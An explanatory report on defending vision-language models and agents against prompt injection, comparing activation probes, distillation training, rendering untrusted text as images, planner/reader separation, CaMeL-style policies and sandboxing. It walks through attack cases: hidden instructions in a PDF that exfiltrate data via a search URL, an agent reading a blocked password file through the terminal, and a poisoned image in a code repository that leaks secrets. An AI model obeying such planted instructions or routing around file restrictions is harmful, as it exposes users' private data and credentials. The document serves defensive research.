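Each layer of a model turns the vectors it receives into new vectors, called activations. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, looked for a difference between the activations of a model that is answering the user and those of a model that is obeying an injected instruction. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B attacked images along with an answer of each kind and recorded the activations. Then they trained a probe, a simple classifier that calculates

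P = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the activation, w and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the score into a probability that the model is following the attacker. The probes were almost 100% accurate in most layers. The two behaviours thus leave clearly different traces inside the model, even when the attack succeeds.

ARGUS, the defence that Lu and colleagues built on this finding, has three steps.

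1. A separate probe in the early layers checks whether the request contains an injection. If it finds none, the model answers as usual.
2. If it finds one, ARGUS shifts the activations in the middle layers towards following the user, for every token of the answer.
3. A probe in the late layers then checks the finished answer. If the model still seems to be following the injection, ARGUS replaces the answer with a refusal.

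The core of the second step is

a′ = a + αv

where v is the direction that leads from obeying the attacker to obeying the user, and α is the strength of the shift. A strong shift in an arbitrary direction of this kind damages the answers. Lu and colleagues therefore searched for a combination of directions that kept as many of the user's answers correct as possible. They also calculated the smallest sufficient strength for each token after the first. With v = −w, it is

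α = max(0, (w · a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

The margin τ reflects how far activations typically lie on the user's side of the boundary when the model follows the user. For example, if the probe's score w · a + b is 2, τ is 3 and ‖w‖² is 10, then α is 0.5. The shift lowers the score by 0.5 × 10 = 5, from 2 to −3, which is well on the user's side. If the score is already below −3, α is zero and the activation stays the same.

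#### Results on images

In the image tests, Lu and colleagues placed an instruction to print a random string beside each picture, in black text on a white background. The model's task was to answer a question about the picture.

| Defence | Obeyed the injected instruction | Correct answers, attacked images | Correct answers, clean images | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% | None |
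| Warning in the system prompt | 10.7% | 38.2% | 42.7% | 6 ms |
| Random noise | 7.6% | 34.3% | 46.8% | 1 ms |
| Training on attacked examples | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% | None |
| Removing the text with an image-editing model | 0.0% | 48.5% | 49.3% | 12.9 s |
| ARGUS without the final check | 4.3% | 46.4% | 49.6% | 3 ms |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% | 3 ms |

ARGUS's steering stopped most attacks, and its final check caught nearly all of the rest. Accuracy on clean images was unchanged because the first probe rarely flagged them as attacks. The image-editing model did slightly better than ARGUS on attacked images but took about 13 seconds for each one.

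The evidence for ARGUS is narrow. The test used one small open model for images and only one kind of injected instruction, which never covered or mixed with the picture's own content. Nobody adapted the attack to get past ARGUS. Lu and colleagues assume that attackers have no access to the model's weights, but anyone can download Qwen2-VL-7B and study its activations. Customers of a commercial API can't read or change activations, so only the provider could add such a defence.

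Another group, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), later tested ARGUS on other models in *Erase the Injected Region*. They used 75 different injected instructions, including requests to change the language of the answer or add an advertisement. On images, ARGUS reduced full compliance with these instructions from 16.9% to 4.4% on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and from 6.3% to 0.4% on the smaller 3B version.

Hong and colleagues also found that ARGUS could block unrelated work. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the version trained on images refused 82.9% of the 3B model's answers. The final check caused these refusals without any steering. In the original design, the later steps run only after the first probe finds an injection, so a faithful implementation might refuse less often. A developer would still need to test the final check on ordinary requests before using it.

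### Training on images with the instruction blanked out

Hong and colleagues' own method, ERASE, published in October 2026, changes the model permanently and adds no probes. It needs training images in which the position of the injected text is known, so that software can paint only that region white. One copy of the model, the teacher, stays fixed and receives the blanked image with a question. A second copy, the student, receives the attacked image with the same question and learns to respond as the teacher does.

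The student writes an answer one token at a time. At each step, both copies assign a probability to every possible next token, given what the student has written so far, and training reduces the difference between them:

ℓ = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P is the teacher's probability for token x, Q is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the next token should be the total on a receipt. The teacher gives the correct total a probability of 90%, but the injected text has lowered the student's probability to 30%. If we group all other tokens together, the loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.79. The loss is zero wherever the two copies agree, so training concentrates on the tokens whose probabilities the injected text changes.

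The teacher sees the attacked picture with the injected text blanked out, rather than the original picture. This keeps the attacked picture's dimensions and layout, so the student learns to ignore the text without also having to adjust for a change of shape. On the 3B model, accuracy on attacked images was 54.1% with the blanked picture as the reference and 52.6% with the original. After training, the model handles new images without anyone having to locate the injected text.

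| Measure, images only | 3B, undefended | 3B, ERASE | 7B, undefended | 7B, ERASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed the original test instruction | 4.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Obeyed one of the 75 varied instructions | 6.3% | 0.0% | 16.9% | 0.1% |
| Correct answers, original attack | 42.6% | 54.1% | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| Correct answers, varied attacks | 39.7% | 51.5% | 46.0% | 58.2% |
| Correct answers, clean images | 51.7% | 52.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |

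Each figure comes from 1,000 images, so an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. On six tests of maths, reading and perception, the 3B model's average score fell only from 58.5% to 58.0%. The version of ARGUS trained on images averaged 29.7%, largely because of its refusals.

Plain random noise also reduced compliance with the original injected instruction to zero on both models, though it lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 12 percentage points. Two training methods first developed for text attacks, SecOPD and Meta-SecAlign, reached zero too. An attack that random noise can defeat does not separate good defences from mediocre ones, so ERASE's zeros are weak evidence of its quality. Its measured advantage is that it preserves more of the user's task, with accuracy on attacked images of 54.1% on the 3B model and 59.7% on the 7B model, compared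 with 51.7% and 58.4% for SecOPD.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attacks and that their method assumes software can separate the injected region from useful content. In their pictures, the injected text sat in a strip along one edge. On a real invoice, it could sit among the line items or in the notes field, where covering it with a white patch might also remove the price. The trained model doesn't need the text's location, so the training might also work in such cases, but this is untested. The general tests also don't show whether the model would still follow printed instructions when a user wants it to, such as the steps in a photographed manual.

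### Turning untrusted text into a picture

Zhang and colleagues' defence, Pictionary, uses models' tendency to follow typed instructions more readily than instructions in images. It converts untrusted text, such as an outsider's email, into a picture of black words on white before the model receives it. The developer's rules and the user's request remain text. The model can still read the email but is less likely to follow instructions in it. The method requires no training and works with commercial models.

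The researchers attribute the effect to how companies train models. A base model mostly continues text, and companies then train it to follow instructions using examples that are almost all typed. In Qwen3.5-9B, this later training raised the success rate of injections in text from 2.4% to 69.0%, but when the same injections were in images, the rate rose only from zero to 4.8%.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models with seven fixed attack templates. The DirectInject benchmark put the attack in a document the user supplied, while AgentDojo put it in a tool result during simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. For the banking tasks, they then pooled all the attacks found by two automated attackers and seven human experts, who spent 144 hours. A case in the pooled test counted as a successful attack if any of the pooled attacks worked, including those designed for images. Each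 cell gives the attack success rate with text, then with the same content as an image.

| Model | DirectInject, fixed attacks | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | AgentDojo banking, pooled adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 14.3% → 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% → 0.0% | 1.5% → 0.8% | 97.6% → 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8% → 0.0% | 19.0% → 16.7% |
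| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% → 0.0% | 29.2% → 7.7% | 83.3% → 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% → 7.1% | 50.8% → 12.3% | 77.8% → 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% → 46.4% | 90.0% → 49.2% | 100.0% → 97.8% |

Pictionary helped most on models that were easy to attack through text. On Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, adaptive attacks worked almost as often through images as through text. The percentages for these two models are consistent with about 42 test cases, which would make each gap a single case. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite remained almost completely exposed.

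#### Why image text can still trigger tool calls

Even fixed attacks often worked after their text was converted to images. On DirectInject, pictures of text led Gemini 3.1 Pro to make the attacker's tool call in 55.4% of cases, and Grok 4.3 in 64.3%. Chen and colleagues' September 2026 attacks, designed as images from the start, triggered an exact unwanted call from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 47% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' fixed attacks never succeeded on those two models as images in DirectInject, even though any call to the target tool counted as a success there, whatever its arguments.

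The studies used different tasks and tools, so their rates are not directly comparable. But their results are consistent if models give image text less weight than typed text and a determined attacker can compensate for that. Converting text to images makes attacks written for text less effective, but it does not make images safe.

Pictionary therefore suits email bodies, web pages and other material that arrives as text. It does not protect against an instruction in a photographed receipt, because that instruction is already in a picture, and Zhang and colleagues exclude such attacks from their claims. The finding is also another reason to render PDF pages as images and discard the text layer, since a model may be less likely to follow an instruction in a picture than the same instruction in text.

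The conversion reduces accuracy for some models. On AgentDojo, the change in the share of user tasks completed under attack ranged from a loss of 14.4 percentage points to a gain of 9.7, depending on the model. On a set of real programming problems, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate fell from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 66% to 57%, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%. One misread character can ruin a code edit, and an expenses assistant could likewise misread a digit in a bank account number. Images also cost more to process than the text they replace, though total costs at most doubled in the researchers' measurements.

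The benefit may not last. Zhang and colleagues expect a smaller gap in models that learn to act on images, including agents trained to operate a computer from screenshots.

### Reading a provider's robustness figures

Companies often report a new model's resistance to prompt injection in its system card, the document released with the model. These results are useful for an image product only if the test placed injections in images or screenshots, because resistance learned from text carries over only partly to images.

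The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, an attack with a 5% chance of success would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Real attempts are seldom independent, because some requests are much easier to attack than others, so it is better to measure the rate over repeated attempts than to estimate it this way. Sansoterra and colleagues' attacks on the requests split between image and text succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B 13.2% of the time with one answer per request, and 38.6% of the time when a success in any of three answers counted. Mixed training reduced these rates to 4.4% and 7.0%.

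A card may also report the rate for a whole product with its filters on. A developer who uses the model through an API may not get those filters and should look for the rate for the model alone. The pooled rates of 11.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 16.7% for GPT-5.5 come from outside researchers who allowed many attempts per case. However, those tests covered only pictures of text in banking tasks and predate GPT-6 Astra, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models would respond to a doctored photograph.

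## Keeping the part that reads images away from the part that acts

Even a well-trained model follows some hidden instructions, and nobody can predict which ones. Several designs therefore assume that the model that reads an image may be fooled, and limit what can happen next. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle these designs share, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted material, that material must be unable to trigger a harmful action. Ordinary software enforces the limit, so a more persuasive instruction does not weaken it.

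| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What it guarantees | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The typed request | One action from a fixed menu | Results and files can't influence the choice | Deciding what to do after seeing a result |
| Plan-then-execute | The typed request, before any file | A fixed list of tool calls | A file can't add a tool call | Tasks whose steps depend on a file |
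| Two models | The request to one model, the file to the other | Tool calls from one, checked values or sealed text from the other | Free text from a file never reaches the model that acts | Tasks in which the acting model must read the file |
| CaMeL-style system | As for two models, plus labels and rules | A program that software runs or stops | Data also goes only where the rules allow | The same tasks, and any action the rules forbid |

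### A fixed menu of actions

An action selector turns a request into one of a few actions that the developer wrote in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot that can link to the customer's last order or open the settings for passwords or payments. The result goes to the customer and never returns to the model, so text in it can't influence the model's later choices.

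An expenses product could have a model choose from a menu of "file a receipt", "show my claims" and "contact finance". When an employee attaches a photo and types "file this", the model receives only the typed words and picks "file a receipt". Ordinary code then passes the photo to a program that handles receipts. If the model also received the photo, a hidden instruction could make it pick the wrong item, but it still couldn't pick anything outside the menu.

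The menu limits the product to requests that its developer foresaw. An employee who types "file this unless it looks like the one from Tuesday" needs a model that can examine a result before deciding. The product also still has to read the total on the receipt, and the selector doesn't protect that step.

### Choosing the steps before opening the file

In plan-then-execute, a model writes a list of tool calls from the typed request before it receives any untrusted data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, the plan has one call that reads the calendar and one that sends an email, with the manager's address already filled in. A malicious calendar entry can't add a third call or change the address, but it can change the body of the email.

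For the receipt assistant, the plan might be to read the photo, look for a duplicate, file the claim and email the employee a confirmation. An instruction hidden in the photo to fetch a colleague's records would have no effect, because the plan contains no such call, but one to change the amount could still work. The plan also protects only what it fixes in advance, so if one step sends a reply to whatever address appears on an invoice, whoever wrote the invoice chooses the recipient.

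*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026) describes tests of that weakness on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks. The attacks planted false data that looked legitimate and contained no instructions. They succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 40.7% of the time against plan-then-execute. AgentDojo contains text and no images, but a false total on a receipt would exploit the same weakness.

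When a task involves many files, a developer can also process each one separately. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model opens every file in the same conversation, an instruction in one file can affect how the agent treats the others. In their safer version, a separate model call examines each file and returns only yes or no. A malicious instruction can then at most get its file classed as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by sending a real invoice.

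### One model to read and another to act

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, receives the user's request and can use tools. The reader, or quarantined model, handles untrusted material and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them and runs the tool calls.

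The planner works with names instead of contents. If a user requests a summary of the latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it under a name such as VAR1. The planner issues an instruction to summarize VAR1, the reader writes the summary, and the controller stores it as VAR2. The planner then issues an instruction to display VAR2, and the controller inserts the text only at that point. Willison allows the reader's answer to go to the planner only if software can verify that it is one of a fixed set of categories.

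For pictures, the reader is a vision-language model, and the planner may not need vision. The separation doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it applies equally to faint text, optimised pixel patterns and wordless puzzles that OCR can't read. An uploaded picture normally arrives in the user's message, so the controller has to replace it with a reference before the planner receives the request. The controller also has to remove the original filename and any text that OCR has extracted.

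Willison described the proposal as "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the planner defeats it. Users can make that mistake too. If an employee pastes a paragraph from a hotel's invoice into a request, the planner receives a stranger's words as if they were the employee's own.

The planner also treats a hostile user's typed request as trusted. As a partial remedy, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the request from the model's context once it is no longer needed. For example, a car dealer's chatbot can turn a customer's message into a database search, delete the message along with any demand for a discount, and then write its reply from the search results alone.

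### One receipt, step by step

Suppose an employee photographs a restaurant receipt for 48.50 and types "file this". In the picture, someone has hidden an instruction to claim 480.50 and send a colleague's expense records to an outside address.

| Component | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The photo and the typed request | The request and the reference "file 1", to the planner |
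| Planner | "File this", "file 1" and the list of tools | A plan: read file 1, look for a duplicate, file the claim, confirm to the employee |
| Reader | The photo and a fixed question about it | A date, an amount and a merchant name |
| Format check | Those three values | The same values, or a rejection |
| Controller | The plan and the checked values | Calls to the expense tools |
| Planner | "Claim filed" or "duplicate found" | An order to send the matching standard message |

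The format check is a few lines of ordinary code. It accepts a date only if it falls within the last 90 days, and an amount only if it is a number from 0.01 to 500.00 with two decimal places. A merchant name is harder to restrict, because even a 40-character limit leaves room for a short command, so the check accepts only names from the company's list of, say, 2,000 merchants. It sends any other receipt to an employee.

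These rules allow

90 × 50,000 × 2,000 = 9,000,000,000 ≈ 2³³

different answers. An attacker with complete control of the reader could pick any of them, but 33 bits is only about as much information as four typed characters. The answer has no room for a sentence. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, restrict their reader in a similar way, to true or false, whole numbers, decimals, dates and choices from a list.

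The attempt to steal the colleague's records fails because the reader has no email tool, its answer can't pass on the request, and the plan has no step that fetches other people's records.

#### The false amount

The claim for 480.50 goes through because the amount is valid. The employee sees 48.50 on the receipt while the accounts show almost ten times as much. By changing the date, the attacker might also stop the duplicate search from finding an earlier claim for the same meal. The search result, "duplicate found" or "not found", is a single bit, which Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) argue in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* can be enough to make a planner follow the wrong path.

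Their remedy is to check such a value against an independent source. Software works out the expected value from trusted data alone, then compares it with the reader's answer. If the employee paid by company card and the card record shows 48.50, the software rejects 480.50. An attacker can make this comparison fail but can't get a chosen figure accepted. The check also catches accidental misreadings. A cash receipt has no card record, so a person would have to compare the proposed amount with the photo.

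#### The free-text field

Suppose the finance department also wants the guests' names and the reason for the meal. No list can cover every possible answer, so the controller can store the reader's note as sealed text and copy it into the claim, while the planner receives only confirmation that a note exists. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu et al., 2026) handles free text this way in an agent that operates websites.

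Sealing protects this planner, but any instruction in the note is now in the expense database. A manager's assistant might later read the week's claims to prepare a summary. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how an instruction stored in a database can cross from one agent to another, even when each agent separates planning from reading. If one agent's output includes the stored text and the next agent treats that output as a request, the attacker's words reach a planner. The note has to keep its low-trust provenance label in the database, and every later assistant has to use its own separate reader to process the note.

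### Rules that follow the data

Hiding text from the planner doesn't prevent the wrong value from reaching a tool. Willison gives the example of the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". The assistant has to take the document's name from the meeting notes, and perhaps Bob's address too. An attacker who can edit the notes could substitute a confidential file or a different address without changing the plan.

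CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this by checking the data as well as the steps.

1. The planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The reader extracts values from untrusted material, and the interpreter stores them as variables.
4. Each variable carries labels that record its sources and who may read it.
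5. Before every tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

A policy for the receipt assistant's email tool could be

allow only if recipients ⊆ readers(contents)

which means that everyone who receives the message must be entitled to read everything in it. If the label on a colleague's expense records permits only that colleague and the finance department to read them, the interpreter refuses to send them to a stranger. It refuses even if the plan includes an email and the reader has supplied the stranger's address.

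CaMeL rules out the same tasks as the two-model design and also blocks legitimate actions that a policy forbids. Someone also has to write the policies, and a policy about email recipients is much easier to write than one covering every use of a company's accounts.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Planted false data was much harder to stop. In the July 2026 tests, CaMeL's two-model design alone reduced the success rate of those attacks from 49.1% to 25.0%, and adding the data-flow policies reduced it only to 23.1%. Labels record where a value came from, not whether it is true, so a policy based on them could not distinguish a true total from a false one taken from the same receipt.

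### Agents that work from screenshots

CaMeL suits AgentDojo because AgentDojo's tools have clear names and defined inputs, such as "send email" with a recipient and a subject. An agent that operates a computer through screenshots mostly clicks at coordinates, and the same click could open a page or delete a file. Its planner normally studies each new screenshot before choosing the next click, which it can't do when it is isolated from untrusted content.

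#### Planning without seeing the screen

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a complete program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear on the screen. While the program runs, a separate vision-language model finds buttons and describes the screen, and the program uses these descriptions to answer yes-or-no questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

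This design, known as CaMeL-CUA, often failed to complete the user's task. The researchers tested it on OSWorld, a collection of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and reported that it retained up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Of the 109 automatically scored tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection, CaMeL-CUA solved 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt, which is the rate a user who asks once would experience.

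An attacker can also change what a fixed program's clicks do. Most of the programs include a step to close cookie notices, so an advertisement that looks like one can get clicked and open the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among branches that the planner wrote. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each target, but some attacks got past both checks. In a separate test, Choudhary and colleagues placed misleading content on a forum page and made CaMeL-CUA vote a post down in four of five runs, although the program had correctly called for voting a different post up.

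#### Hiding the untrusted parts of the screen

Newer designs let the planner see the screen after software has covered the parts where outsiders can add content. Nikolić and colleagues use the page's underlying code to find comments, reviews and advertisements, and replace each one, including any pictures, with a labelled placeholder. When the planner needs the hidden content, it queries a reader, whose answer must fit one of the restricted formats.

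None of the attacks succeeded, including strengthened versions of those in WASP, a benchmark of injections on websites. On ten purpose-built websites, the agents completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, a site for software projects, some questions, such as what feature a user was requesting, could not be answered in a restricted format. The agents completed the tasks that depended on those questions only when a person could approve the reader's text before the planner received it.

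Someone has to mark the untrusted regions, and any they miss stay visible to the planner. To avoid this, Seip and colleagues' system, SA-CUA, covers the whole screen and then reveals only the regions that its rules identify as the work of the site or program itself. In 160 hand-labelled screens, it left no untrusted free text visible. When the same two models marked untrusted regions by Nikolić and colleagues' method, they left 37% and 44% of such text on web pages visible. However, SA-CUA also covered more than half of the trusted content.

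The researchers compared SA-CUA with CaMeL-CUA and an unprotected agent. The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the planner.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, CaMeL-CUA | Tasks completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections the agent need not read (42 tasks) | 7.1% | 97.6% | 73.8% | 100.0% |
| Injections mixed into the task (65 tasks) | 38.5% | 98.5% | 27.7% | 81.5% |
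| False values of the expected type (78 tasks) | 38.5% | 60.3% | 29.5% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld, no attack (36 tasks) | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 38.9% |
| Ten purpose-built websites, no attack (99 tasks) | – | 91.9% | 19.2% | 49.5% |

No attack succeeded against either protected agent. SA-CUA resisted the false values by checking them against independent sources, such as the user's contacts or information the planner already had. When a check failed, the agent usually abandoned the task, which is safe but unhelpful. The last two rows show the drawbacks in everyday use. Most people's tasks involve no attack, and SA-CUA completed far fewer of those than the unprotected agent. It also used 4.2 times as many tokens, even with caching.

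#### Planning one action at a time

Secure-CUA gets much closer to normal performance. At each step, its planner receives a masked screenshot and writes a short program for the next action only. The program specifies in advance what to ask the reader and how to use the answer. A separate model also uses the masked screenshot to find where to click, so misleading content can't redirect the click as it did with CaMeL-CUA.

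On 400 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of working copies of websites, Secure-CUA completed 53.55%, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for CaMeL-CUA. The averages cover three models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) and five runs of each task. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the unprotected agent. Choudhary and colleagues wrote the masking rules by hand. They ran these tasks without attacks, so their claim that Secure-CUA is secure depends on a proof that assumes every untrusted region is labeled correctly.

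#### Avoiding the screen

On some websites, an agent can work without screenshots. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built an agent called Baya that writes its whole program using a documented set of functions for each site. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks, while an ordinary agent with the same functions and a browser completed 66.7%. In WASP, no attacks succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% succeeded against the ordinary agent. Baya was slower, taking 327 seconds per task compared with 87 for the ordinary agent.

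These results offer little evidence about hidden instructions in images, because Baya takes its data from the functions and doesn't process the page. *Prismata* (2026), which describes another way to confine web agents, covers only text input. Baya's approach still suits the receipt assistant, because the expense tools already have defined inputs and only the receipt needs a model that can read images.

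### Whether a general assistant can work this way

The main reason to separate reading from acting is that neither filters nor training stops every attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current kinds of language model. Removing a tool from the part that reads images protects against attacks nobody has thought of, which testing can't cover because it only shows whether a model resisted the attacks someone tried.

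Current models resist many attacks even without this separation. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their harder attacks on Anthropic's computer-use service with its default safety filters. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task, while Claude Sonnet 5 sent a sales report to an impostor in two cases. Ten failed attacks are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, so even the Opus result gives limited assurance to a company whose agent can move money.

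The main objection is that people often want the next step to depend on what a document or picture contains. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to find an email from the boss and do whatever it says. No planner can write those steps until the email has been read, and Baya can't support such a request. SA-CUA asks the user to be more specific. A photographed manual poses the same problem. *Twin Agent* (2026) adds that planning in advance works poorly for long tasks such as software engineering, because the agent has to keep examining results and revising its approach.

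Such requests may be less common than they seem. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, classified 860 WebArena tasks by hand. They judged that a fixed program could complete 81% without any model at run time and the other 19% with a reader that had no tools. No task required the program to take new steps from the content of a page. The wording of a request also matters. "Add the action items in this email to my to-do list" only copies text, so a two-model assistant can do it, but "complete the action items in this email" lets whoever wrote them decide what the assistant does.

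That classification gives an upper limit on what separation could do today. It assumes that every website offers a complete set of functions, but the forum in WebArena has functions for only 33% of its tasks. WebArena's tasks also have definite outcomes that software can score, so they probably include fewer open-ended requests than a general assistant receives.

Separation is the most dependable way to stop a picture from adding actions, but the values read from the picture can still be false. A receipt assistant loses little from separation because it handles every receipt in the same few steps. A general assistant could keep its planner isolated by default and make an exception when the user asks it to follow a picture. Nikolić and colleagues suggest a restricted mode for these exceptions, in which the planner receives the content normally withheld from it but loses access to risky actions.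 A user who wants help with a photographed assembly manual would hardly notice the restriction, while one who wants the assistant to pay whatever is due on a photographed bill would have to approve the payment.

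## Limiting what tools can do and what data can leave

Some assistants can't separate the part that reads files from the part that acts, and others suspend that separation when a user asks them to follow instructions in a document. Both need limits that still work after a hidden instruction has misled the model. Developers can build these limits into the tools, the accounts the tools use and the network, where they don't depend on how the model interprets an image.

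### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three abilities that let an attacker steal data when a single agent has them all: accessing private data, taking in content that an attacker may have written or drawn, and communicating with the outside world. The attacker can put an instruction in the content that makes the agent send the private data out. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these abilities.

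A demonstration against Notion, an application for shared notes and databases, shows how abilities that each look harmless can together leak data. In September 2025, Abi Raghuram hid instructions in a PDF as white text on a white background. When a user asked Notion's agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, to summarise the PDF, the instructions could lead it to collect details from a private client list and put them into a web address. The agent's search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so an ordinary search sent the data out. Willison notes that removing support for addresses would have prevented this leak. Users would still have been able to summarise PDFs and search the web.

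Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, as Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* explains. "Changing state" covers any lasting change, such as a new entry in the accounts, so Meta's rule applies to a false expense claim, whereas Willison's covers only data theft.

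A diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) overstates safety by labeling every pair of properties "Safe". An agent that reads strangers' files and can edit records might still delete or falsify those records, even if none are private. According to its text, the rule is meant only to avoid the most serious consequences.

The receipt assistant has all three properties because it reads a hotel's invoice, searches expense records and sends email. A developer could meet Meta's rule by splitting the work into two sessions, as in the two-model design. One session would read the invoice and pass only checked values to the other, which would search and file.

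### Permissions for a single task

Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the access its current task requires. A login usually grants much more. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. To file a receipt, for example, an assistant only needs to send one standard message to one employee, but with the company's email login it can send anything to anyone.

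The developer can replace the general email tool with one that accepts only a claim number. Ordinary code then looks up the employee who made the claim, fills in a confirmation template and emails it to them. A misled model could trigger a confirmation for the wrong claim, but it couldn't choose the recipient or write the message.

Separating the tools for reading and writing limits the damage in a similar way. A tool that runs any database query would let a misled model read or change every record. The receipt assistant needs only one tool that checks for duplicates and returns yes or no, and another that creates a draft claim. Neither has to edit or delete old claims. The software can also choose the tools from the typed request before the file is opened, so that "show my claims" enables only reading. By contrast, Willison describes an MCP server for GitHub, the site where developers share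 code, that could read public comments, open private projects and publish proposed changes. It supplied all three dangerous abilities by itself.

Credentials should expire soon after the task ends, so a token might last five minutes rather than 90 days. Expiry mainly hinders a thief who copies the token and tries it later. A misled agent could still use the token immediately, so the token should also permit only the intended action, such as creating one draft claim for one employee. The software can add the token to the call outside the model's context, so that the model can't disclose it as it could the personal details that Chen and colleagues put in a system prompt.

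### Isolated execution

Agents that write code also run it, and no short list of allowed tools can cover everything a program might do. Developers therefore run such agents in an isolated environment that is deleted after each task. The environment has a copy of the task's files, no passwords and only the network access the task requires. If a hidden instruction leads the agent to run a destructive command, the command damages only the copy.

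Many agents run with less protection. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes agents that run inside GitHub's automated workflows, with a command line and often access to tokens and secrets. Most agents on GitHub also receive the source text of comments and documents, including parts that GitHub does not display to people. A safer workflow has two jobs. The agent proposes a change in a job that has no secrets. After someone approves the change, a second job, which runs no model, uses the secrets to publish it.

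Restricting one tool is much weaker than isolation. In November 2025, Google's coding program Antigravity refused by default to open certain files, including the one where developers often keep passwords. But its agent could also run terminal commands, and in a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor, Gemini used one to read the protected file. A rule in the operating system would have applied to both the file tool and the terminal. Leaving the passwords out of the environment would have been even simpler. Where an agent must have credentials, Willison recommends using ones for test accounts with strict spending limits, to limit losses if they are stolen.

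Isolation does not protect accounts held elsewhere, such as the calendar in the Gemini CLI demonstration, or make the agent's finished work safe to publish.

### Protecting memory and configuration

Many agents read a configuration file at the start of each task, and some keep notes from earlier sessions in a memory file. If an attacker gets an instruction into either file, it can take effect weeks later in a session with no suspicious upload. GhostCommit, the July 2026 attack that hid instructions in a PNG, worked through a configuration file.

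Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed an attack called GhostCommit in *We put the exploit in a picture. The AI code reviewer never opened it*. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, they put instructions in an image and submitted it to a software project, along with a file of coding conventions that referred to the image. Human reviewers tend not to open images, and two automated review tools, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, skip them by default, so the change passed review.

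Later, a developer asked a coding agent to write some routine code. The agent read the conventions, opened the image and copied the project's passwords and keys into the new code, in a form that secret-scanning tools did not recognise. Anyone who could read the published code could recover them.

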